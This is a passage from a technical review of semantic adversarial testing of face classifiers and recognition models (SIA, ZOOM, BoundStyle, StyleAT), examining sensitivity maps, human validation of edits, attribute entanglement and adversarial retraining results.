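Luo's thesis also includes two moustache classifiers and two perceived-gender classifiers with planted biases. In each pair, one classifier had a planted link to pale skin and the other to smiling. ZOOM detected the planted attribute each time. These pairs are stronger evidence than the age classifier alone. If pale skin had a tall bar only because StyleGAN changes more of the picture when it makes skin paler, it should have come first in both moustache maps. Instead, the tallest bar in each map was for the attribute linked to moustaches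 in that classifier's training data.

The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to affect the map much either. ZOOM gave similar maps for an age classifier when the researchers replaced "a face with" by phrases such as "a portrait of a person with".

These tests show that a map can reveal a dependence that dominates the classifier. We can't tell from them whether the map ranks the smaller dependences correctly, because nobody planted those and their true order is unknown. In ordinary photographs, few attributes agree with a label 99 per cent of the time, so the dependences a developer is looking for will usually be weaker than the planted ones. A harder test would plant several biases of different strengths and check whether the bars rank them in the right order. For example, bangs could match the label on 95 per cent of photographs, lipstick on 80 per cent and pale skin on 65 per cent.

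The heights of the bars for planted biases are another reason for caution. The researchers trained a second age classifier with lipstick in place of bangs and the same numbers of photographs. For bangs, the scale of AttGAN's chart runs to 0.9 and that of ZOOM's to 0.5. For lipstick, both end at 0.25, so lipstick can have at most a quarter of the total, compared with 14 per cent if all seven attributes had equal shares. ZOOM's chart for an age classifier with no planted bias also ends at 0.25. The network may have relied less on lipstick because it covers a small part of the picture, or the editors may draw it too faintly to have much effect. Either way, a developer who saw a bar of 20 or 25 per cent couldn't tell whether it came from a nearly perfect shortcut in the training data or from ordinary training.

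The planted-bias test also doesn't test SIA's own measure. The comparison used AttGAN as the editor but scored the attributes by the change in probability, as ZOOM does. It therefore supports AttGAN as an editor for this purpose, but doesn't show whether bangs would have stood out in a map of distances.

### Lipstick or bushy eyebrows?

The two published maps of eyeglasses classifiers conflict over lipstick and bushy eyebrows, which were tested for both. Lipstick and age stand out in SIA's map, and bushy eyebrows in ZOOM's. Age couldn't have stood out in ZOOM's map because *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* tested only smiling, bangs, beard, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, lipstick and pale skin there.

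The classifiers are unlikely to be the main reason for the conflict, because both are ResNet50 networks trained on CelebA with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The editors and the faces differ, and could explain part of it.

The difference in measures alone could also reverse the order of the bars. Suppose an eyeglasses classifier treats both lipstick and bushy eyebrows as evidence against glasses, and eyebrows count ten times as much. Half of the test faces wear lipstick and a seventh have bushy eyebrows. On faces without glasses, SIA could remove each attribute only where it is present, so lipstick's bar would be 3.5 times as tall as the bar for eyebrows. ZOOM could thin the eyebrows on any face, so its chart would put eyebrows first. Whether the real classifiers treat eyebrows this way is unknown, because neither chart shows the direction of an effect.

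A fairly simple experiment could show how much of the conflict comes from the measures. SIA can already attack through one attribute at a time, so a tester could run it that way on the eyeglasses classifier and record both the distance moved and the probability before and after each attack. If bushy eyebrows came first by probability and lipstick by distance, the choice of measure would be enough to explain the conflict. If lipstick came first by both, the more likely cause would be the editors, the faces or the limits on the edits.

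## Did the edit change the correct answer, or something else as well?

Every measure of sensitivity assumes that the editor did what the tester asked. If adding lipstick flips a classifier's answer, the tester counts an error and attributes it to the lipstick. The tester would be wrong if human viewers also changed their answer, if the editor softened the jaw while colouring the lips, or if faint noise in the picture caused the flip.

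### Do people still give the same answer?

Perceived gender is the hardest case, because the label records how a face looks to other people, which lipstick and beards affect. If an attack flips a gender classifier's answer on 88 of 100 faces, and people would change their answer on 30 of those, only 58 of the flips are errors. If people would also change their answer on 5 of the other 12 faces, the classifier is wrong about those 5, although they count as failed attacks.

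SIA holds AttGAN's gender attribute nearly fixed, but this restricts only one of the editor's inputs. Viewers may still judge a face's gender differently once it has lipstick or a thinner beard, and Luo and colleagues didn't ask viewers whether they did. If the attribute steps were as small as they state, most edits were probably too faint to change viewers' judgments, but their published sensitivities suggest the steps were larger.

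*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* had participants compare an original picture with the version edited by ZOOM and say whether they agreed that the correct answer for the target model was still the same. For faces, the agreement rate was 94.12 per cent in one group and 90.76 per cent in the other. For cats and dogs it was slightly lower, at 89.92 and 88.26 per cent.

So people thought that 6 to 9 per cent of the face edits had changed the correct answer. That share would matter a lot for an attack that flips 10 per cent of answers, but ZOOM flipped up to 93 per cent of a perceived-age classifier's answers when it searched over several attributes. If the lower agreement rate holds for those edits, at least 83 of the 93 percentage points are still classifier errors.

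It may not hold, though. The published rates combine all the face pictures, and people should find it easier to agree that a face still has no glasses than that it still looks young. The question was also leading, since participants saw both pictures and only had to agree that they were consistent. A stricter test would show the edited face alone and ask how old the person looks.

### Matched faces with human labels

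Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, took the correct answer for every edited face from human raters. They built their test in four steps:

1. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, and people rated each one for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling and hair length.
2. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that gives the direction in StyleGAN2's style space along which the ratings change.
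3. From each of 1,000 starting points they generated eight matched faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They call such a grid a transect.
4. Five people rated each of these 8,000 faces for every attribute, and also for how fake it looked.

The two rounds came to about 520,000 ratings. At 1.2 cents each, that is roughly 6,200 dollars, and the work took about ten hours.

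Raters sometimes saw a different attribute from the one the edit was meant to produce. In one grid, StyleGAN2 was supposed to generate a woman, but the raters saw a man. Balakrishnan and colleagues treated the raters' judgments as the correct answers, so a classifier whose answer changed when the raters' did made no error. The researchers discarded faces that looked fake or that raters found ambiguous, along with children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

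They then tested two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset meant to be more balanced. For comparison, they used photographs of members of parliament from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB). In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used PPB to show that three commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. The two ResNets showed the same pattern on a replica of PPB.

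On the matched faces, skin tone had no consistent effect on errors. Both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict each classifier's errors from 17 yes-or-no properties of the face. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, but skin tone had a negligible one.

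They think the two tests disagree because hair length and skin colour are correlated in PPB, which has almost no light-skinned women with short hair. Suppose a classifier gets 20 per cent of short-haired women wrong and 5 per cent of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 80 per cent of the dark-skinned women in a dataset have short hair and 10 per cent of the light-skinned women do, the error rate is 17 per cent for dark-skinned women and 6.5 per cent for light-skinned women. The classifier appears to depend on skin colour, although only hair length affects its errors.

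The cause matters to a developer who wants to fix the classifier, because the PPB result suggests adding photographs of dark-skinned women to the training set, while the matched faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour. Whatever the cause, the classifier still has a higher error rate for dark-skinned women in PPB, and the people it misclassifies are no better off if the cause is hair rather than skin colour.

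The finding about skin colour is also less certain than the regression suggests. After collecting the ratings, the researchers noticed that StyleGAN2 tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Earrings may help a gender classifier recognise women, which would lower its error rate on dark-skinned women, the group where tests on PPB had found a problem. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the regression couldn't correct for them.

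### Is it still the same person?

Face recognition needs a different check, because raters have to compare two faces. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) took up this problem, which Balakrishnan and colleagues had left for later work. The researchers built 48,000 pairs from 10,200 synthetic faces and collected 555,000 human judgements, some about attributes and some about whether a pair showed the same person. A synthetic face has no true identity, so these judgements served as the correct answers for testing three public recognition models.

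In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller check on real people's faces after two attacks. Their own attack, BoundStyle, searches StyleGAN3's latent space, while DiffPrivate, by Minh-Ha Le and Niklas Carlsson, searches the latent space of a diffusion model. Each of 181 participants judged 30 pairs of pictures. In 20 of the pairs, both pictures showed the same person, and in some of those 20, one picture had been altered by one of the attacks.

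The table shows how often participants recognised that an attacked picture and a clean one showed the same person. The other columns give an undefended ResNet recognition model's accuracy under attack on the two photo collections the pictures came from, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and VGG-Face. The two attacks measure their budgets in different latent spaces, so a budget of 3 for one isn't comparable to a budget of 3 for the other.

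| Attack | Budget | People (%) | ResNet on LFW (%) | ResNet on VGG-Face (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | 1 | 64.8 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| BoundStyle | 1.5 | 57.3 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| BoundStyle | 2 | 48.2 | 70.8 | 59.6 |
| BoundStyle | 3 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 34.6 |
| DiffPrivate | 2 | 69.8 | 98.6 | 67.7 |
| DiffPrivate | 3 | 67.2 | 93.5 | 51.0 |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 54.9 | 71.8 | 30.3 |
| DiffPrivate | 5 | 54.5 | 41.7 | 22.6 |
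| DiffPrivate | 6 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 17.4 |

Under BoundStyle, the network recognised people more often than the participants did at every budget. At a budget of 3, two thirds of the participants' answers were "different", so a network that rejects the match gives the same answer as most people. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest budgets as stress tests, not realistic conditions.

The comparison is rough, because the participants and the network may not have judged the same pictures. The participants were also right on only about 85 per cent of unedited pairs, while the network recognised at least 99 per cent of unedited matching pairs. Matching photographs of strangers is difficult, and a friend might still recognise a face that a stranger couldn't. So the results don't prove that the larger edits changed the person's identity, but they do make it hard to call every missed match an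 error.

At DiffPrivate's two largest budgets, people recognised the faces more often than the network did. This may be because DiffPrivate's pictures contain something that affects the network but not people.

### How CelebA's correlations get into the editor

An editor learns to add heavy makeup by comparing faces with and without it. If 90 of 100 faces with heavy makeup are women, compared with 30 of 100 faces without it, the difference between the two group averages includes 60 per cent of the difference between an average man and an average woman. Editing a face along this difference adds makeup but also makes the face look more feminine.

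Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, ran into this problem when they tested a classifier that predicts whether a person is smiling. It was right on 89.3 per cent of CelebA photographs, but the kind of error it made differed between groups:

| Group, by CelebA label | Non-smiling faces labelled "smiling" (%) | Smiling faces labelled "not smiling" (%) |
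|---|---|---|
| All faces | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| Heavy makeup | 19.0 | 4.1 |
| No heavy makeup | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Women | 16.5 | 5.0 |
| Men | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| No beard | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| Beard | 10.7 | 11.7 |

The classifier predicted a smile too readily for people with makeup and not readily enough for people with beards. But makeup, beards and gender are correlated in CelebA, so we can't tell from the photographs which of them affects the classifier.

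To separate them, Denton and colleagues trained a generative network on CelebA. They found a latent direction for each attribute with a linear classifier, much as InterFaceGAN does, using 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it. For makeup, they balanced both groups by smiling and by CelebA's "Male" label, which should remove the effect in the example above. They then moved faces along each direction $d_a$ and measured the average change in the smile classifier's output $f$:

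$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(G(z + d_a)) - f(G(z))\right]$$

Edits to makeup, age, hair colour and stubble all changed some of the classifier's answers, although the mouths looked nearly the same to the researchers. Despite the balancing, makeup edits sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. The generative network was also trained on CelebA, so its latent space may have linked these attributes before anyone looked for an editing direction. The edited faces are better evidence than the photographs that something other than the mouth affects the classifier, but they don't show that it is the makeup.

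Denton and colleagues proposed a direct test in which raters see a face before and after an edit and judge how much every other attribute has changed, but they left it to later work. They also decided not to edit the "Male" attribute, partly because doing so would change multiple features that are associated with gender in CelebA's pictures.

### Reducing the side effects

Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced entanglement by changing the edit directions. Suppose a latent space has two dimensions, with longer hair in the direction (1, 0) and a more feminine face in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which we call the gender direction. A step of length 1 towards longer hair also moves the face by 0.6 in the gender direction. Subtracting 0.6 times the gender direction from the hair direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), which still lengthens the hair but no longer moves the face in the gender direction. In the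 researchers' examples, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine before this correction, but not after it.

The correction only works for attributes that somebody has rated, and it assumes that each attribute follows a straight line through the latent space. Even with the correction, lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard. The researchers think this is probably why longer hair didn't raise the classifiers' error rate on men, since a beard makes a long-haired man easier to classify.

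If raters have scored the edited faces, a tester can also correct for side effects afterwards. Suppose a lipstick edit raises a classifier's score by 0.30, but raters report that it also increases eye makeup by 0.4 on their scale. If other edits show that one unit of eye makeup raises the score by 0.5, then eye makeup accounts for 0.20 of the rise and lipstick for 0.10. A regression makes this correction for all the rated attributes at once. It can't correct for attributes that nobody rated, such as the earrings.

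### When CLIP checks its own edits

ZOOM's developers used CLIP in place of raters. They ran the adversarial search on one attribute at a time and recorded how much CLIP's score changed for every attribute. They arranged the average changes in a matrix with one column for each edited attribute and one row for each scored attribute. The largest values were mostly on the diagonal, so an edit to bangs mainly changed CLIP's score for bangs. They conclude that the attributes are reasonably well separated.

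This is weak evidence because ZOOM also uses CLIP to choose the edits. It builds its "lipstick" edit from the style coordinates that move a picture towards the word "lipstick" in CLIP's embedding space, so CLIP's lipstick score should rise whatever the picture shows. If CLIP associates lipstick with a narrower jaw, the edit may narrow the jaw and still raise the lipstick score. The matrix also has no row for attributes that aren't on the list. The researchers acknowledge that they assume CLIP is unbiased and covers all the relevant attributes.

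The matrix can still reveal some failures. If editing bangs had changed the moustache score as much as the bangs score, something would clearly be wrong. But a matrix without such failures only shows that the edits match what CLIP associates with the words. Human ratings of the same pictures would remove the circularity, and Balakrishnan and colleagues' costs suggest that this is affordable. Collecting five ratings on each of seven attributes for 1,000 pairs of pictures would take 35,000 ratings and cost about 420 dollars at 1.2 cents each.

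### Noise that nobody sees

An edited face can keep its label, appear to change only in the requested attribute, and still fool the model through faint noise. Asking people whether the picture looks real doesn't rule this out, because a photograph with an ordinary pixel attack would look more real than any of ZOOM's synthetic faces, even though the noise alone would cause the model's error. ZOOM's participants identified the synthetic picture in 62.12 per cent of face trials in one group and 71.79 per cent in the other (guessing would give 50 per cent). If they guessed whenever they saw nothing wrong, they noticed something in about 24 and 44 per cent of trials.

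Shapira and colleagues ran four tests to find out whether BoundStyle and DiffPrivate fool recognition models with visible edits or with noise.

The frequency test subtracted the clean picture from the attacked one and used a Fourier transform to split the difference into coarse and fine patterns. A change in lighting or face shape is mostly coarse, while pixel noise is mostly fine. For BoundStyle, over 90 per cent of the energy lay within a radius of about 15 from the centre of the spectrum, where the coarsest patterns are. For DiffPrivate, the radius was about 30. DiffPrivate therefore makes finer changes, but these aren't necessarily noise, since wrinkles and strands of hair are fine as well. The test also measures the size of the changes rather than their effect on the model, so the remaining energy, under 10 per cent for BoundStyle, could in principle affect the model most.

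**Filters that remove noise.** JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters remove faint patterns but leave a beard or an older face in place. If a filter restores the correct match, the visible edit was probably not enough to fool the model. Shapira and colleagues filtered pictures from attacks that weren't designed to survive filtering. Against BoundStyle, ordinary filters raised the ResNet's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, and DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it again with a diffusion model, lowered it by up to 6. Against DiffPrivate, ordinary filters raised accuracy by up to 31.5 points and DiffPure raised it by up to 36.6.

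This is the most direct of the four tests because it measures the effect on the model. But DiffPrivate normally stops as soon as it fools the model, so many of its faces may lie just past the threshold, where almost any small disturbance could restore the match. This could explain part of the difference. Running both attacks for a fixed number of steps and then filtering the results would show how much of the difference it explains.

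**Training on pixel attacks.** A model that has learned to resist pixel noise should do better against an attack that relies on it. The researchers trained the ResNet on BoundStyle's faces, with and without added pixel attacks, and tested both versions on LFW. Adding pixel attacks to the training raised accuracy from 38.0 to 47.2 per cent against DiffPrivate at its largest budget. Against BoundStyle, it changed accuracy by at most about 1 point in either direction. The test used 216 photo pairs, so the improvement against DiffPrivate is about 20 pairs and the changes against BoundStyle are two or three.

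The noise in this training had a budget of 24/255, compared with 1.5/255 to 4/255 in SIA's experiments, so it wasn't especially faint. The result still fits the idea that DiffPrivate relies partly on noise. Noise isn't the only factor, since the model trained on pixel attacks still failed on more than half of the pairs.

Shapira and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the BoundStyle attack's changes to the latent code varied most. They then looked at the five faces that had moved furthest along each of the top five directions. The faces showed ageing with thinner hair and more beard; different lighting and nose shape; a younger look with smoother skin; a different head pose; and a slightly different face width.

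This shows that BoundStyle makes changes people can name, but not that those changes fool the model. Qiu and colleagues' attack also used edits with clear names, but those edits almost never worked without the optimised mixture. A tester could check BoundStyle in the same way, by moving faces only along the five named directions and counting how often the model still fails.

Together, the tests are good evidence that some of DiffPrivate's success comes from noise. The tests showed no clear sign of noise for BoundStyle. That is reassuring but weaker evidence, because the low filter results could also come from pushing faces far past the threshold.

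### Noise in SIA's maps

SIA deliberately adds noise to the pixels, by up to 1.5/255, and this about doubled its success rate against the eyeglasses classifier. About half of its successes therefore seem to depend on the noise. The sensitivity map doesn't show this, because it records how far each attribute moved even on faces that the classifier would have labelled correctly without the noise. The noise can also change the direction of an attribute's gradient, which changes the height of its bar.

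A tester could find out how much this matters by computing the map again with the pixels fixed. The attack could then adjust only 15 attribute values, which leaves very little room to hide noise. Luo and colleagues already ran this version to measure its success rate. If lipstick and beards still ranked highest for the perceived-gender classifier, the pixel changes wouldn't explain their rank. The filter test would also be easy to run on SIA's finished pictures, although AttGAN already removes much of the noise when it redraws the face.

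These checks wouldn't show whether AttGAN changes the jaw along with the lipstick. Luo and colleagues support their use of AttGAN with example pictures in which most attribute changes look right to them, and they note that it has trouble making long-haired people bald. Raters would have to check whatever these examples don't cover.

### What to publish with a map

A developer who publishes a sensitivity map could make it much more credible by including these controls:

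- The share of edited faces to which raters, seeing only the edited face, give the same label as before. The error rate should use the raters' new labels. For a keypoint detector, this means marking the points again on the edited faces.
- Raters' scores before and after each edit for all the attributes on the list, along with any other changes they notice.
- The model's error rate on faces that the editor redraws without changing an attribute, and on faces with an ordinary edit and no adversarial search.
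- The same map with all pixel changes switched off.
- The share of errors that remain after JPEG compression or light blurring, and the model's accuracy on unedited photographs that have gone through the same filter.

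## Does training on edited faces repair the weaknesses?

Training on edited faces makes a model much more resistant to the attack that produced them. It gives less protection against other attacks, and there is little evidence that it reduces mistakes on real photographs.

### A repair procedure

Suppose the sensitivity map of an eyeglasses classifier has a tall bar for lipstick, and the developer has ruled out editing errors and hidden noise. A sensible repair would take five steps:

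1. Check the weakness on real photographs. If the classifier misses glasses on 6 per cent of people with lipstick and 2 per cent of people without it, the weakness is probably real, although age or other makeup could be the cause. If the rates are equal, the bar may come from the editor.
2. Collect photographs of people with lipstick, or add lipstick to existing ones. The new faces must include people with glasses as well as people without, or the classifier may learn that lipstick means "no glasses".
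3. Retrain the classifier on these faces with their correct labels. If the faces are edited, train a second copy for equally long on faces that the editor has redrawn without changing an attribute. The second copy shows how much of the improvement comes from extra training and from getting used to the editor's pictures.
4. Attack the retrained classifier afresh, using a different editor.
5. Repeat the first step on photographs that the classifier has never seen. Make a new map with a longer attribute list too, in case the classifier has replaced lipstick with something else.

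None of the experiments described here covers all five steps. Most retrain the model and then attack it again with the same editor.

### One pass through 30,000 attacked faces

Luo and colleagues attacked 30,000 CelebA photographs with SIA and trained their eyeglasses classifier on the results for one epoch, which is a single pass through the images. They trained two other copies in the same way on images from PGD and SPT. They then measured accuracy, in per cent, on 10,000 test photographs:

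| Classifier | Unedited | FGSM, 1.5/255 | PGD, 1.5/255 | SIA, 1.5/255 | FGSM, 4/255 | SIA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 99.63 | 73.97 | 50.63 | 12.59 | 22.47 | 4.56 |
| Trained on PGD | 99.54 | 86.55 | 81.98 | 27.90 | 22.09 | 10.85 |
| Trained on SPT | 99.51 | 77.76 | 16.52 | 74.01 | 41.78 | 10.55 |
| Trained on SIA | 99.52 | 94.01 | 86.90 | 67.07 | 45.51 | 12.57 |

Training on SIA's images causes only about 11 more errors per 10,000 ordinary photographs. But it raises accuracy from 50.63 to 86.90 per cent under PGD and from 12.59 to 67.07 per cent under SIA.

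Luo and colleagues conclude that robustness from SIA training transfers to other attacks "but not vice versa". The transfer from SIA fits the table, since the SIA-trained classifier does best under four of the five attacks. But "not vice versa" is too strong, because training on SPT protects against SIA better than training on SIA does, and training on PGD more than doubles accuracy under SIA.

The transfer is also less impressive than it looks, because SIA's images contain pixel noise and the other two test attacks consist entirely of it. The table has no attack that edits only attributes, and none that uses another editor. Luo and colleagues didn't try training on a mixture of PGD and SPT images, which might have protected against both kinds of change just as well. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) also combines attribute and pixel changes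 in one attack, arguing that attribute changes alone cause only a limited fall in performance.

SPT training lowered accuracy under PGD from 50.63 to 16.52 per cent, so a developer who trained only on attribute edits could leave the classifier far more vulnerable to noise. The paper doesn't specify whether Luo and colleagues computed fresh attacks for each retrained classifier, but this drop suggests they did, because images designed to fool the original classifier would be unlikely to fool a retrained copy so much more often.

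Most of the protection disappears when the pixel budget grows. At 4/255, the SIA-trained classifier gets only 12.57 per cent of SIA's images right. Luo and colleagues give no result for PGD at that budget.

(The SIA figures for the original classifier are hard to reconcile with the earlier attack experiment. There, SIA succeeded on 68.2 per cent of faces at 1.5/255, which would leave accuracy near 32 per cent instead of 12.59. The FGSM and PGD figures agree to within about 2 points, so the SIA settings may have differed.)

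We also can't tell whether retraining fixed the weaknesses shown in the original map. Luo and colleagues report how unevenly the retrained classifier's sensitivities are spread, but they don't publish its sensitivity to each attribute, so lipstick and age could still rank highest.

### Training with very few examples

Edited faces might also help when a classifier has seen too few examples of an attribute. Luo and colleagues tested this with 30,000 CelebA photographs, of which only 300 (1 per cent) showed the attribute the classifier had to detect. They trained an eyeglasses classifier and a bangs classifier from random weights, with and without 30,000 additional SIA images. The test set had 2,500 faces with the attribute and 2,500 without.

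They compared SIA with four standard methods. Reweighting makes errors on rare examples count for more, and resampling repeats those examples. CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another, while AutoAugment applies ordinary changes such as rotations and colour shifts. A second experiment started from pretrained networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both:

| Training method | Eyeglasses, random start | Bangs, random start | Eyeglasses, pretrained | Bangs, pretrained |
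|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.20 | 62.68 | 97.93 | 92.50 |
| Reweighting | 91.82 | 63.42 | 98.33 | 92.04 |
| Resampling | 88.44 | 59.14 | 98.15 | 91.51 |
| CutMix | 66.12 | 50.00 | 98.16 | 90.63 |
| AutoAugment | 89.92 | 51.26 | 98.42 | 91.11 |
| SIA | 94.28 | 70.14 | 98.48 | 90.31 |
| SIA and reweighting | 94.24 | 79.36 | 98.73 | 93.04 |

Trained from a random start, the ordinary bangs classifier found only 26 per cent of the people with bangs. Adding SIA images raised this to 41 per cent, and reweighting the larger set raised it to 60 per cent. The classifier trained with CutMix labelled every image "no bangs", which gave it an accuracy of 50 per cent.

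These gains may come less from the attack than from the extra labelled data it relied on. AttGAN was trained on all of CelebA, which includes far more than 300 labelled examples of bangs. Luo and colleagues don't specify which photographs they edited to make the extra 30,000 images. If the photographs came from the full training set, about 4,550 of the new faces would have bangs, and those examples could explain the improvement on their own. Training on the same 30,000 photographs without the edits would have settled the question.

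The benefit nearly disappears with pretrained networks. SIA raises accuracy on eyeglasses by about half a percentage point but lowers it on bangs from 92.50 to 90.31 per cent, the worst result in that column. Combining SIA with reweighting brings accuracy on bangs to 93.04 per cent. Luo and colleagues credit pretraining with making the networks less susceptible to imbalance. But they describe this experiment's training data as having CelebA's natural proportions, in which bangs are 15 times as common as in the first experiment, so the smaller imbalance could also explain the reduced benefit.

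*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) uses edited faces to train detectors of individual facial movements, many of which are rare in real data. It reports better results than other methods for training with limited data. The editor first neutralises the person's expression and then suppresses movements that tend to accompany the requested one. This suppression matters for any repair with edited faces, because if every edit that raised the eyebrows also opened the mouth, the detector would learn to associate the two.

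### Repeating the attack during training

In SIA's retraining experiment, the images came from an attack on the original classifier. Once training changes the classifier, those images may no longer target its weaknesses. The usual remedy is to keep attacking the model as it learns. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, express this goal for attributes as

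$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{|\hat{a}_i - a_i| \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x_{\hat{a}_i}, y_i)$$

The inner part finds the attribute values $\hat{a}_i$, within the budget $\epsilon$, that cause the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the resulting images, which keep their correct labels $y_i$.

Their algorithm first trains the classifier on ordinary images. Every few epochs it then takes a sample of the training images, searches for new attribute values, and adds the redrawn images to the training set. But the search doesn't look for the highest loss, as the formula would require. It lowers

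$$L_{\text{cls}} - \beta\left(\lambda_1 \|z - z'\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|a - a'\|^2\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is low when the classifier still gives the original answer. The other terms measure how far the classifier's internal features $z$ and the attribute values $a$ have moved. Suppose edit A has a classification loss of 0.9 and a distance term of 1.0, while edit B has 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the totals are −0.1 and −0.6, so the algorithm selects B, which has the lower total. SIA would select A because its classification loss is higher. The algorithm therefore searches for images that differ from the originals but that the classifier still recognises. This probably reduces the risk of changing the correct answer, but the search may miss the most damaging edits.

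Gokhale and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, small photographs with corruptions such as fog and blur, and computer-drawn blocks, but not on faces. In the block test, the classifier had to name a block's colour. In one training set, small blocks were always in the upper left, medium ones in the upper right and large ones in the lower right, while the test set had other combinations of size and position. The researchers report that their method outperformed the alternatives on all three kinds of image. Faces would be harder, because making a face look older can also change other attributes, whereas moving a block can't change its colour.

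They also claim that their training resists small pixel attacks better than methods designed to resist them. Luo and colleagues later wrote that the resulting model is not robust to such attacks, but they didn't include the model in their own tests.

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* applies repeated attacks to face classifiers. In each round, ZOOM edits a batch of StyleGAN faces to fool the current classifier, and the classifier then trains on those faces together with CelebA photographs. The researchers tested the result on 10,000 edited faces. Flip resistance is the share of faces on which the classifier keeps its original answer. All figures are percentages:

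| Measure | Age, ordinary | Age, retrained | Big lips, ordinary | Big lips, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CelebA | 86.10 | 86.29 | 74.36 | 75.39 |
| Flip resistance, 25 search steps | 19.54 | 97.36 | 14.12 | 99.19 |
| Flip resistance, 100 search steps | 9.04 | 95.65 | 5.93 | 88.91 |

These are the largest improvements in any of the retraining experiments, but the test uses the same attack and generator as the training. For big lips, extending the search from 25 to 100 steps lowers flip resistance by 10 points, so a longer or better search might lower it further. The researchers report no test with another editor.

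Flip resistance doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a classifier that called everybody young would score 100 per cent. Accuracy on CelebA rules out a failure that extreme, but the training labels are the classifier's own answers to the unedited faces, so training can reinforce its mistakes. The ordinary age classifier is wrong on about 14 per cent of CelebA's test photographs. If it makes as many mistakes on generated faces, training teaches it to keep a wrong answer on about one face in seven. Using human labels would avoid reinforcing the classifier's mistakes.

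Training on edited faces improves accuracy on real photographs only slightly, by about one more correct answer in 500 photographs for age and about one in 100 for big lips. This is evidence that the training does no harm overall, but it doesn't show that the training repairs a particular weakness, because the researchers didn't sort the photographs by attribute.

### Hardening a face recognition model

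StyleAT, the defence by Shapira and colleagues, trains face recognition models on images from their own attack, BoundStyle. The attack needs StyleGAN3 to redraw the given photograph almost exactly. An encoder estimates the latent code, an optimiser improves it, and a further step adjusts the generator itself to fit the face. BoundStyle then searches for a change $\delta$ to the code $l$ that lowers

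$$L_{\text{atk}} = \mathrm{sim}\left(F(G(l + \delta)),\ F(x_e)\right)$$

$G$ is the generator, $F$ turns a cropped and aligned face into an embedding, and $x_e$ is a photograph of the same person that the system already holds. As the similarity falls, the model stops recognising the person. If $\delta$ is longer than the budget, the attack shrinks it without changing its direction. For example, with a budget of 2, a change of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6).

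The attack can use any change that StyleGAN3 can make, so it isn't restricted to a list of attributes. But it doesn't produce a sensitivity map, and a developer can't focus it on eyeglasses.

StyleAT starts from a trained recognition model and continues training with three losses:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{semantic}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{pixel}}$$

The first uses ordinary photographs, the second uses BoundStyle's edits, and the third adds pixel noise to those edits. For ResNet the weights are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. Each part is a triplet loss, which compares a face $a$ with another photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of a stranger:

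$$\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(a, n) - \mathrm{sim}(a, p) + \mu\right)$$

Suppose the margin $\mu$ is 0.3, the stranger's similarity is 0.5 and the matching photograph's is 0.7. The loss is 0.1. If an attack lowers the matching similarity to 0.4, the loss rises to 0.4, and training adjusts the model to bring the edited face back towards the right person. For each face, StyleAT uses the most similar stranger in the batch, which makes the task harder.

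The slowness of earlier attacks was the main obstacle to this kind of training. DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, takes about 79 seconds per image, so one pass through StyleAT's 52,269 training pairs would take roughly 48 days on one graphics processor. BoundStyle takes 8.3 seconds with its usual 30 steps, and training uses only three. On the undefended ResNet at a budget of 3, three steps do about 80 per cent as much damage as 30.

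Even so, training one model takes four days on eight processors, and Shapira and colleagues needed several runs to find good settings. Preparing the training faces takes another nine processor-days, but this only has to be done once.

They tested the result on 216 pairs of matching photographs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. For comparison, they included DOA, a defence that trains on faces with adversarial patches. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet in per cent, with every attack computed against the defended model:

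| Attack and budget | LFW, undefended | LFW, DOA | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, DOA | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 83.8 | 80.6 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 69.9 | 81.4 |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5 | 35.4 | 50.7 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
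| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 86.6 | 30.3 | 38.1 | 41.9 |
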